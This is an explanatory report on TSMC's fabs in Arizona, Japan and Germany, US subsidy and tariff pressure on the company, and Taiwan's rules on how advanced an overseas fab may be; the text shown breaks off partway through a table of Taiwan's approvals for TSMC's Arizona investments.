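# TSMC's overseas fabs, US pressure and Taiwan's rules for keeping advanced chipmaking at home

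## What TSMC is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. It makes processors for Apple, Nvidia and AMD, which design them but have no chip factories. In TSMC's factories, called fabs, machines build up circuits layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. One wafer holds a few dozen large AI processors or several hundred phone chips.

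A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. TSMC's recent nodes run from N5 and its refinement N4 through N3 and N2 to A14, with A16 as a variant of N2 that delivers power from the back of the wafer. The industry calls N3 "3-nanometer", but the number is a label and doesn't have to match the size of any part of the chip. Chips made on a newer node run faster or use less power. TSMC said on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, that A14 would run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power. Most AI processors consist of several pieces of silicon mounted close to stacks of fast memory. Once the wafers are finished, separate plants join these parts in a step called advanced packaging.

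Most of this work happens in Taiwan, largely because TSMC develops its nodes in Hsinchu and first runs them in fabs near the engineers who developed them. Suppliers and packaging plants have gathered around the same sites over decades. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in July that developing a node like A14, building the fabs and reaching full output now takes five to seven years.

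TSMC has long run older fabs in China and one in Washington State. The plants it has started since 2020 are far bigger undertakings, and they stand at very different stages, which is hard to see from the investment totals in press releases. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Plant | Process | Stage | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona, first fab | N4 | Producing | Since late 2024 |
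| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Built, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2, A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth fab | N2, A16 | Site preparation (July 2026) | No date |
| Arizona, fifth fab | Not specified | Ground broken 4 December 2026 | No date |
| Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |
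| Kumamoto, first fab | Mature nodes | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | N3 | Under construction | 2028 |
| Dresden | Mature nodes | Under construction | End of 2027 (original plan) |
| Texas | N2 or newer | Proposal only | 2031, if TSMC builds it |

### Arizona

Only the first Phoenix fab is making chips. TSMC says the fab began high-volume production on N4 in the fourth quarter of 2024 and that its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* makes the same claim, but its source is also TSMC, which does not publish yields for individual fabs.

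The orders lend the claim some support. Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for iPhones, iPads and watches in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That is less impressive than it sounds, because one device can contain several of these chips and the figure doesn't show Apple's total supply. It is still a substantial volume for a demanding customer. AMD has also validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors in Phoenix.

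TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but has yet to sell a chip from it. Crews must first install the machines that print, etch, coat and inspect the wafers, then connect them to power, gases, chemicals and very pure water. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), citing the newspaper Nikkei, put the start of installation between July and September 2026. By July, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) put it in the fourth quarter. Wei confirmed in October that installation was under way, according to the Chinese transcript of TSMC's earnings call that the journalist 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

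Engineers then run test wafers through the whole line, which involves many hundreds of steps, and adjust the machines until enough of the chips work consistently from batch to batch. A customer must also qualify its own design on the new line, because small differences between machines can change a chip's speed or power use, and a chip made in Phoenix may not behave identically to one made in Taiwan. Output climbs to volume only after that, and many of the chips then still need packaging. TrendForce put the time from installed tools to qualified, ramped-up lines at up to a year.

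TSMC's current target for N3 in Arizona is the third quarter of 2027, a date also given in EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). Tools were still being installed in October 2026, so there is little room for delay if qualification takes the full year.

This date, which TSMC describes as an acceleration, is about a year earlier than its previous plan for the second fab but about a year later than the original. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) said that the fab would start making 3-nanometer chips in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, the year NIST, the US standards agency that houses the CHIPS Act program, gave in its account of the project. In January 2026, Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027, saying that American clients had pressed for more speed, as Focus Taiwan reported. The first fab narrowly met the 2022 plan's target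 of starting N4 production in 2024.

TSMC lists N2 and A16 for the third fab, with volume production by the end of the decade. Focus Taiwan reported Wei as saying in January that tool installation would begin later in 2026, but Chen gave September 2027. Chen's later report is probably more reliable, because construction of the third fab had only recently started in January, and the 2026 date fits the second fab so well that the two may have been confused. If tools do arrive in September 2027, the Phoenix fab could produce N2 chips in late 2028 or 2029, somewhat ahead of TSMC's target.

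The fourth fab has moved more slowly than Wei first suggested. In April 2025 he expected work on the third and fourth fabs to begin that year and planned to use both for N2 and A16, according to TrendForce (2025). TSMC was still applying for a permit for the fourth in January 2026, and by July it was preparing the site.

TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 and dedicated a second Phoenix campus, South Campus, the same day. It gave no production date. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that the two campuses cover 2,000 acres and that TSMC's list of processes for them runs from N4 to A14, the newest. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028 but has set no year for making it in Arizona. AMD has said it will use A14 there for future high-performance products, without naming one. Before that, it plans to make sixth-generation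 EPYC processors on N2 in Phoenix, also without a date. The Arizona dates matter because Taiwan's government limits how closely an overseas fab may follow the newest process at home.

TSMC has not given a firm number of Arizona fabs beyond the fifth. When it raised its Arizona pledge to $265 billion in July, Wei told analysts this meant "four or more" additional fabs, and agreed that the figure combined wafer fabs with packaging plants. The City of Phoenix counted four more wafer fabs for N2 or newer processes and 12 facilities in all, while EconoTimes gave a range from six to more than ten wafer fabs. Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and customer demand. It seems fair to treat everything after the fifth fab as an intention that a weaker market could postpone.

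If TSMC completes its Arizona plan, the state will hold around 30% of the company's capacity for N2 and newer nodes, according to the City of Phoenix. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reported the same share for an earlier, smaller version of the plan. Either TSMC expects its capacity in Taiwan to grow about as fast as in Arizona, or the figure is out of date. Either way, most of the newest capacity would stay in Taiwan.

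Packaging is the Arizona site's weak point, particularly for AI chips. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant there in 2026 and has not said which products it will handle, or when. Until such a plant is running, AI processors made in Phoenix may still have to be packaged elsewhere, and packaging lines are scarce. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in July that the company's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he therefore welcomed competing suppliers.

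### The Texas proposal

TSMC has confirmed only that it is considering Texas. In October Wei said the company had started to evaluate sites outside Arizona, including Texas, and had sent a team. In November its application for a Texas tax incentive became public. Texas school districts levy property tax, and the incentive lets them limit the taxable value of a large project for ten years.

In filings covered by GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026), TSMC describes one or more fabs for logic chips on N2 or newer processes, south of College Station in Brazos County, Texas, at a cost of $22.6 billion. The state comptroller, who runs Texas's finances, estimates that the tax deal would cut the project's school operating taxes over 20 years from $759.3 million to $405.2 million. Production would start in 2031, according to Downing's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t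 make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (2026), and $14 billion of the cost would go on tools and equipment, most of it in 2030.

KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) reports that the comptroller has recommended the application and that the school district will hold a public hearing on 10 December. The district and the governor must both agree before any tax deal takes effect, and TSMC could still decline to build. Its application names a new parcel of land in Arizona as the alternative. TSMC may be seriously considering that site, but it also has an incentive to show that it could build elsewhere, because it is asking for a tax break. TSMC says publicly that the plan is not final and that it filed the papers to keep its dealings with the local community open, as 謝 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster in *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*.

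Wei also disclosed talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk plans to build. He left the form of any partnership open but said TSMC would have to operate the fab.

### Kumamoto and Dresden

TSMC owns its Arizona business outright and fills its plants there with orders from American designers of phone, server and AI chips. Its plants in Kumamoto, on the southern Japanese island of Kyushu, and in Dresden, Germany, began as joint ventures with local companies that buy chips.

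TSMC owns most of the Japanese venture, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), and Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso own the rest. TSMC owns 70% of the German venture, European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Public money covers a large part of the cost. Japan's government has promised up to about ¥1.2 trillion for the two Kumamoto fabs. It pledged the second installment in early 2024, when the total was worth roughly $8 billion. In August 2024 the European Commission cleared €5 billion of German aid for the Dresden plant, about half its expected cost.

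These partners mostly need older technology. Sony buys chips for camera sensors, and Denso, Bosch, Infineon and NXP supply carmakers and industrial firms. A chip that controls a brake or reads a sensor gains little from N3. It has to be cheap, tolerate heat and vibration, and stay available in the same form for many years, because carmakers do not want to requalify a part midway through a model's life. Kumamoto's first fab and the Dresden plant therefore use 28/22-nanometer and 16/12-nanometer processes, several generations behind N4. The governments had their own reason to pay, since a shortage of such chips had stopped car production lines in 2021.

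TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto has been in volume production since late 2024. In July 2026 Wei said the company was adding capacity there for image sensors, and in Dresden for automotive and industrial chips. Construction in Dresden began in August 2024. The partners planned to start production by the end of 2027 and eventually process 40,000 wafers a month.

In 2024 TSMC planned to use its second Kumamoto fab for processes including the 7/6-nanometer class, with production by the end of 2027. In 2026 it switched the fab to N3, with volume production in 2028, according to comments by Wei that SemiWiki quoted. By April, Focus Taiwan reported, Wei was describing Japan as one of three places, along with Taiwan and Arizona, where TSMC was expanding N3 to keep up with demand from AI and other uses. In October he said the plan was on track.

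Demand probably explains the change. Wei told analysts in July that demand for mature nodes was "not that strong" outside a few areas such as image sensors and power-management chips, while N3 was in short supply everywhere. The division between leading-edge Arizona and old-technology Japan will last only until 2028. The second Kumamoto fab will make the same generation of chip as the second Arizona fab, starting about a year later, and can take the same kinds of order. Dresden will then be the only one of the three sites without a leading-edge process.

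### What overseas production costs

TSMC reports the extra cost of these plants as a loss of gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips. In October 2026 it expected the start-up of overseas fabs to take nearly 2 percentage points off its margin for the year, slightly less than the 2 to 3 points it had forecast in July for the early stage. The company credits its larger scale and cost cutting for the difference. Its longer-term estimate has not improved, and it expects the loss to widen to between 3 and 4 points as more American fabs start up over the next several years.

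TSMC is on track for about $176 billion in revenue in 2026, based on its reported quarters and the midpoint of its guidance for the last one. At that revenue, 2 percentage points of gross margin would be about $3.5 billion of gross profit a year, and 3 to 4 points would be $5 billion to $7 billion.

A new fab lowers TSMC's margins even when nothing goes wrong. Most of its cost is equipment that TSMC buys before the fab has anything to sell, and in the early months the depreciation is spread over few wafers. Starting a new node in Taiwan has the same effect. In July, TSMC expected the start-up of N2 to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, more than all the overseas fabs together. That loss should fade as yields and volumes rise. But the loss from overseas fabs will grow for as long as TSMC keeps opening them, and some of it will remain even when they are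 full, because building and running a fab costs more in Arizona than in Taiwan.

So far TSMC can easily afford its overseas fabs. The *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) listed them as a drag on a gross margin of 59.5%. A year later, the margin was 66.4% despite more overseas production, because demand for AI chips had more than offset the drag.

The margin figures probably understate the gap in production costs, because customers may be paying part of it. Wei said in October that TSMC's prices depend on where a chip is made as well as on the technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. If a wafer from Phoenix sells for more than the same wafer from Taiwan, the higher price offsets some of the extra cost, and the 2 points reflect only the rest.

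Chen reported in July 2026 that the first Arizona fab was contributing to TSMC's earnings. That settles an old doubt about whether TSMC could make advanced chips in the United States without losing money, at least for one fab using a process already well proven in Taiwan. The second fab will be a harder test because its depreciation will start to reduce earnings in 2027, before it has sold many wafers.

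## How the United States has pressed TSMC to build there

Advanced chips cost more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan, so on cost alone TSMC would have little reason to build fabs there. The US government has tried to change that by offering grants, loans and tax credits that cover part of the cost, and by threatening tariffs on chips that TSMC's customers import from Taiwan.

### Grants and tax credits

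In November 2024, near the end of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds chip plants in the United States. TSMC agreed to spend more than $65 billion on three fabs in Phoenix, so the grants would cover about a tenth of that. The department pays in installments as TSMC reaches construction and production milestones, and TSMC said it received the first $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024. The law also restricts recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years.

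Donald Trump called the law "a horrible, horrible thing" and urged Congress to get rid of it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. Congress kept the law, and his administration left TSMC's award in place. But in August 2025 the administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into a government shareholding of about 10%. Officials indicated at the time that they would not seek shares in companies that were raising their US investment, including TSMC.

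The tax credit in the same law is probably worth more to TSMC than the grant. Congress raised it in 2025 from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment. On $20 billion of qualifying spending, the credit comes to $7 billion, which is more than the grant. TSMC also doesn't have to negotiate for the credit.

But to qualify for the credit, a company must start construction by 31 December 2026 (박지은, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진*). TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab 27 days before that deadline, which may well have influenced the date. Any later fab, including the one it has proposed in Texas, would miss the credit if work began after the deadline, unless Congress extends it. On 19 November Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to add five years. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants six. He argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build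 in the United States and the credit makes the investment affordable, so one can't replace the other.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC has raised its Arizona pledge four times. Each announcement came close to a move by the US government:

| Date | Total pledged | What TSMC added | US policy at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | $12 billion | First fab | First Trump administration seeking a TSMC plant |
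| December 2022 | $40 billion | Second fab | CHIPS Act passed in August |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | Third fab | Preliminary CHIPS Act award, same day |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three fabs, two packaging plants, a research center | Trump threatening chip tariffs |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more facilities | Trade deal with Taiwan signed in February |

A week after returning to office in January 2025, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan. Five weeks later he announced the extra $100 billion at the White House with C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman. In April he told a Republican audience that he had given TSMC no money and had only warned it of a large tax if it did not build.

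Trump also announced TSMC's 2026 expansion in Arizona before the company did. Revell (2026), in *Trump says Taiwan is doubling the size of chipmaking plant in Arizona*, reported his announcement on 1 July, two weeks before Wei made his own (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026). The pledge rose by 61%, less than the doubling Trump described for the plant. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce attributed the increase to the trade deal.

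The size of TSMC's investment became unclear again at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December. Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July and that its official investment remained $265 billion, according to KSEV Radio's *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official, asked about the difference, stood by $365 billion. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reported that a White House release repeated that figure the next day. The $265 billion figure is the better one because TSMC is spending the money and has explained the extra $100 billion.

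At the ceremony, Trump also said the new fab would be the first to make 1.4-nanometer chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). That would be A14, which Taiwan's rules would not let Arizona have first. TSMC has not confirmed the claim or named a process for the fifth fab.

TSMC has set no end date for its $265 billion pledge, so its annual spending can't be worked out from the total. Spread over five years, the pledge would come to $53 billion a year; over 15 years, it would be less than $18 billion. TSMC's board still has to approve the money in stages, and Taiwan's government has to approve large transfers of capital. The CHIPS Act award is a contract under which TSMC loses money if it misses a milestone. A pledge made at a press conference carries no such penalty, although a company that abandoned one could expect the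 administration to retaliate, possibly with tariffs.

### The Section 232 tariff

Most of the pressure would come through Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department must first investigate and has 270 days to report. The president then has 90 days to decide whether to act. He does not need Congress's approval, and the law sets no maximum tariff.

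The Commerce Department opened its investigation into chips in April 2025. In August, before the investigation had finished, Trump said he would put a tariff of about 100% on chips and spare companies that were building in the United States. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was 25% and covered very little.

*What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the tariff applies to three customs categories of data-processing machines and their parts. Within those categories, it covers only logic chips whose computing performance and memory bandwidth fall within set ranges, so it includes AI processors but not the chips in ordinary laptops. The tariff also exempts seven uses: data centers, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics and civil industry.

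The data center exception matters most because nearly all AI processors go to data centers. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a category that includes servers, entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff collected. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

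The tariff applies mainly to chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Those chips come from Taiwan and enter the United States before export, so a 25% import tariff is a convenient way to collect the money. The January measure changed little for TSMC's American business. An AI processor made in Taiwan for a data center in Virginia is exempt from the Section 232 duty, so one made in Phoenix has no tariff advantage.

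The exception may not last. Commerce was due to report on it by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by 27 August, according to Stan, and there is no sign that it has since. Stan also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exception would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association represents large technology companies that would pay the duty, so its estimate is probably high. But it has a fair point that a tariff meant to attract chip factories could drive data centers out of the United States.

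In August the administration was considering a much wider tariff that would cover consumer electronics and servers (Ramesh, 2026, *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors*). This would close a large gap, because a duty on chips alone misses the many TSMC chips that enter the United States inside products other companies have assembled abroad.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariffs and that those not building there should expect them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described the exemption as covering companies that commit to US manufacturing, which is a looser condition. TSMC already makes chips in Phoenix, so it would meet either condition in some form, but it doesn't know how much of its Taiwanese output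 the exemption would cover. In October, 이 (2026) wrote in *미국에 더 지어야 관세 면제* that relief would rise with a company's US investment and production, a model that first took shape in talks over TSMC. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, worried that they would have to expand greatly in the United States to get the same treatment.

The wider tariff does not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026. The January tariff remains, and the administration has started to use a similar approach for polysilicon, the raw material for silicon wafers. In August, Trump signed a 15% tariff on polysilicon, to start on 4 December, with exemptions for semiconductor-related companies with US investments (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*).

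### The deal with Taiwan

On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump signed the 25% tariff, Taiwan concluded a deal with the United States that included terms for a wider chip tariff that had not yet been imposed. The terms appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's government is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees, promising to cover lenders' losses if companies fail to repay loans for US projects. In return, the United States would cap its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%, and give Taiwanese chipmakers favorable treatment under Section 232.

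These commitments are less firm than they appear. The Commerce Department described the guarantees as "at least" $250 billion, while Taiwan's cabinet said "up to" $250 billion, according to the Taipei Times. The cabinet gave no timeframe for the company investment and said Washington had accepted a "Taiwan model" in which companies follow their own investment plans.

Lutnick said in January that the $250 billion included $100 billion TSMC had already pledged in 2025. If its July pledge also counts, TSMC alone has promised $200 billion of the total.

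The deal's duty-free quota is the part aimed most directly at TSMC. It sets how many chips a Taiwanese company may import without paying Section 232 duty. During the approved construction period of a new US plant, the quota is 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity, and the company pays a reduced rate on imports above it. Once the plant is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times capacity.

Suppose a company plans a US fab that can process 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month from Taiwan duty-free. When the fab opens, the quota drops to 30,000. At full output, the fab replaces the other 20,000 with American-made wafers, which aren't subject to import duty, so the company can still supply American customers with 50,000 wafers a month duty-free.

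To import more than 30,000 wafers a month duty-free, the company has to start another fab. If it begins a second one of the same size just as the first opens, its quota rises to 80,000 wafers a month (30,000 plus 50,000). If it builds no more after that, the quota falls to 60,000 when the second fab is finished. The formula therefore favors companies that always have a fab under construction. It also favors large plans, since the higher quota is based on planned capacity and starts years before the fab makes anything. A company could exploit this by announcing more capacity than it intends to build, or by building slowly, so much will depend on how strictly the US government approves plans and construction periods.

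The quota's value also depends on how it is counted and who can use it. An N2 wafer sells for many times the price of a wafer on a mature node. If TSMC's US fabs ran older processes than the ones it exported from Taiwan, a quota counted in wafers would therefore be worth far more to the company than one counted in dollars. TSMC's customers, or the companies that assemble their servers and phones, often import the chips, so a quota that only TSMC could use would do little for them. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in its analysis of the January deal that guidance on implementation was still to come.

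For now the quota saves TSMC and its customers very little, because most of the chips it would cover are not subject to Section 232 duties. Its value depends on the wider tariff. The administration can make each new Arizona fab more valuable to TSMC by taxing more chips, without spending money on grants.

The two sides signed the formal trade agreement on 12 February 2026. It then went to Taiwan's legislature for review, and it is unclear whether lawmakers have approved it. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations, said her team had fended off an American proposal to make the agreement conditional on that approval, the Taipei Times reported. She still urged lawmakers to act quickly so that the new tariff rates could take effect. Trump had recently raised tariffs on South Korea after its parliament was slow to ratify a similar deal.

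Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorize tariffs, which left the 15% cap with no tariff to limit. The administration turned to other laws, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties against unfair foreign trade practices. According to TechNews 科技新報's *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026), a 10% Section 301 duty on Taiwanese goods took effect on 24 July and was expected to have little effect on advanced chips.

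In November the US Trade Representative proposed duties on Taiwan of up to 15%, or alternatively 25%, after a further Section 301 investigation. 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reports that chips, computers and servers would be exempt and that a hearing will follow in January 2027. Taiwan's cabinet said it was confident of preserving the February agreement. 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, explains that the proposal leaves out goods that already come under Section 232. The exemption for chips may therefore be weak evidence of American goodwill.

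The court's ruling did not affect Section 232, so the legal basis for the chip tariff and the quotas survived. Taiwan's gains for its other exports are less secure. A 25% duty would be higher than the 20% rate it had negotiated down in January.

### Demands for a share of Taiwan's production

Lutnick has also asked for a fixed share of chip production, which the deal doesn't contain. In September 2025 he proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and Taiwan the other half. Cheng replied that her team had not agreed to such a split and would not do so. In January 2026 Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain to the United States. Cheng called this unrealistic and said the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen first in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads Taiwan's National Science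 and Technology Council, said Taiwan would not let its chip industry be "hollowed out".

On 6 December 2026 Lutnick again cited a figure of 50%, saying US-made chips would supply that share of domestic consumption, compared with less than 2% when Trump took office, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026). He did not say when this would happen.

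The 50% target is a share of US chip consumption, and Intel, Micron, Samsung and Texas Instruments could help meet it without Taiwan giving up any fabs. Moving 40% of Taiwan's supply chain to the United States would require much more of Taiwan. Even if they closed nothing at home, Taiwanese companies would need two units of capacity in the United States for every three in Taiwan. TSMC plans to put about 30% of its newest capacity in Arizona, which is closer to Lutnick's figure than Cheng's reply might suggest, but that share leaves out older nodes and most of the suppliers and packaging companies that a "supply chain" would include.

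### Tariffs or customers

In Taipei in March 2025, three days after appearing with Trump, Wei said TSMC was building more in Arizona because its American customers wanted the capacity, and he has kept to that explanation since. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the pledge to expand largely to the threat of tariffs. Neither TSMC nor the US government is a neutral source, because the administration wants credit for the investment and TSMC does not want people in Taiwan to think that Washington forced it to move.

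Demand clearly explains a good deal of TSMC's expansion abroad. With N3 scarce, TSMC sped up its second fab in Arizona, but it also upgraded its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which earns it no US quota. It would not have done that if it were expanding only to please Trump.

But a chip shortage alone doesn't explain why TSMC would build fabs in Arizona, where they cost more. The first pledge came in 2020, well before the AI boom, and the later ones followed new subsidies or tariff threats so closely that coincidence seems unlikely. Some customers would want a source outside Taiwan anyway because of the risk of a Chinese attack, but others may want chips made in the US because they expect tariffs on Taiwanese ones. Wei's account is therefore true but incomplete, since some of the demand he describes comes from US policy.

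My best guess would be that customers account for most of the speed and political pressure for much of the location.

The construction dates loosely fit that reading. TSMC has given production dates for the three fabs it had promised by 2024, but none for the Arizona fabs it added after Trump's tariff threats. This suggests that a tariff threat can get TSMC to promise a factory sooner than it can get one built, but the evidence isn't strong, because later fabs naturally have vaguer dates.

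## Taiwan's rules on which processes may go abroad

Taiwanese law requires TSMC to get government permission before it sends large sums to Arizona. Ministers also say that its overseas fabs must stay one or two generations behind its newest process at home, but this rule seems to exist only in their statements, at least for plants in the United States.

### What ministers have said

Taiwan's first written limits on chip plants abroad applied to China. Guidelines from 2002 refer certain investments there to a key-technologies task force that may include the security agencies, according to Lee's *Corporate Double Exposure* (2025). No equivalent document for the United States has been found.

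The Ministry of Economic Affairs has described a wider practice of letting Taiwanese companies make chips abroad only on processes at least two generations behind those they used at home. Economics Minister J.W. Kuo dropped it in January 2025. According to the Taipei Times, he said companies should make their own decisions: "Those were old-time rules. Times have changed." His ministry said TSMC was free to invest in 2-nanometer production in the United States.

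The government had already allowed Arizona an exception to the two-generation limit. It approved the first investment in the Phoenix site in December 2020. When the first fab there began making N4 chips in late 2024, the newest process in volume production in Taiwan was N3, only one generation ahead.

Kuo's position lasted about two months. On 12 March 2025, shortly after TSMC announced an extra $100 billion investment at the White House, Liu Chin-ching, then head of the cabinet's planning agency, told lawmakers that the N-1 rule would apply to it. Under that rule, a process used abroad must be at least one generation behind the newest one used in Taiwan. TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025) reports that Premier Cho Jung-tai backed him. An opposition lawmaker asked whether the N-1 rule that had governed TSMC's plants in China should apply equally to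 the United States. This description of the old rule conflicts with the ministry's account of a two-generation limit, so it is unclear what the old rule required.

In late 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council, described a stricter N-2 rule, which requires a gap of two generations. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* presented it partly as existing policy and partly as something the government was still considering. Lin's council advises on technology, but the economics ministry approves investments.

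Officials have since gone back to vaguer language. In September 2026 the economics ministry's "three priorities" were to keep the largest capacity, the most advanced technology and the most complete supply chain in Taiwan, according to Newtalk's *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元* (2026). TSMC could meet all three even if its overseas fabs were only one generation, or a few months, behind those in Taiwan. N-2 is the latest specific figure from an official, but it is hard to call it settled policy.

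### What Article 22 requires

Taiwan's legislature amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act in April 2025, but the amended act doesn't mention process nodes or generations. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily, nevertheless described the amendment as the legal basis for enforcing the N-1 rule.

Article 22 covers investments abroad by any Taiwanese company or limited partnership. The investor must apply for prior approval if the investment is going to a listed country, involves a listed industry or technology, or exceeds a set amount. It only has to report other investments afterwards. Before the amendment, companies needed prior approval only for investments above NT$1.5 billion (about $46 million), the Taipei Times reported.

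The ministry can refuse an application in whole or in part, or attach conditions, on any of these grounds:

- The investment affects national security.
- It harms Taiwan's economic development.
- It affects the government's compliance with a treaty or international agreement.
- The company has broken labor law and caused a major dispute that is still unresolved.

The wording on security and economic development is broad enough that one minister could block A14 production in Arizona without any N-1 rule and another could lawfully approve it. Lee describes the system as discretionary, and that discretion probably matters more to TSMC than which formula officials use in a given year.

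Even after approving an investment, the ministry can order changes if the overseas business later meets one of the same four grounds, and in a serious case it can order the company to withdraw the investment. That could matter because TSMC can change a fab's process after the ministry has approved the funding. It has already switched its second Kumamoto fab from an older process to N3.

The fines are tiny for a company of TSMC's size. A company that invests without approval faces a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million (at most about $31,000), and the ministry can order it to correct, stop or withdraw the investment. A company that ignores such an order, or fails to meet a condition of approval by the deadline, faces a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million each time (at most about $308,000 at the exchange rate Tom's Hardware used).

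TSMC takes in revenue equal to the maximum fine in less than a minute. The fine is about 0.0015% of the $20 billion that TSMC got approved for Arizona in July 2026. The ministry can fine a company repeatedly, but even a maximum fine every day would total only about $110 million a year.

An order to withdraw would be far more serious than the fine, and so would a quarrel with the government. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan depend on the state for land, water and electricity, and a government fund owns about 6% of the company's shares. It would be very surprising if TSMC ignored the ministry and simply paid the fine.

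It is unclear whether the amended Article 22 is in force. The legislature let the cabinet decide when the article and its fines would take effect. The ministry said it would announce the date after revising the implementing regulation, within six months, which meant late 2025 at the earliest. The new system can't work without that regulation, which has to name the countries, technologies and amounts that trigger prior approval.

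In May 2025, the accounting firm EY Taiwan (安永) told clients that these details were still to come. There is no sign that the cabinet has set a date since. Lawmakers amended the act again in August 2026, but the changes reported in *Taiwan boosts talent retention with innovation law changes* (Chuang, 2026) concerned startups and employee stock pay. If the cabinet hasn't acted, the older version still applies, with its NT$1.5 billion threshold and no fines. TSMC's transfers to Arizona are large enough to need approval under either version.

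### How the ministry has reviewed TSMC's investments

The ministry reviews the capital that TSMC puts into its Arizona subsidiary. TSMC's board first votes for an injection of capital, and the company then applies to the ministry's Department of Investment Review. Newtalk lists the approvals for the United States:

| Approved | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
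| March 2023 | $3.5 billion | $7 billion |
| September 2023 | $4.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
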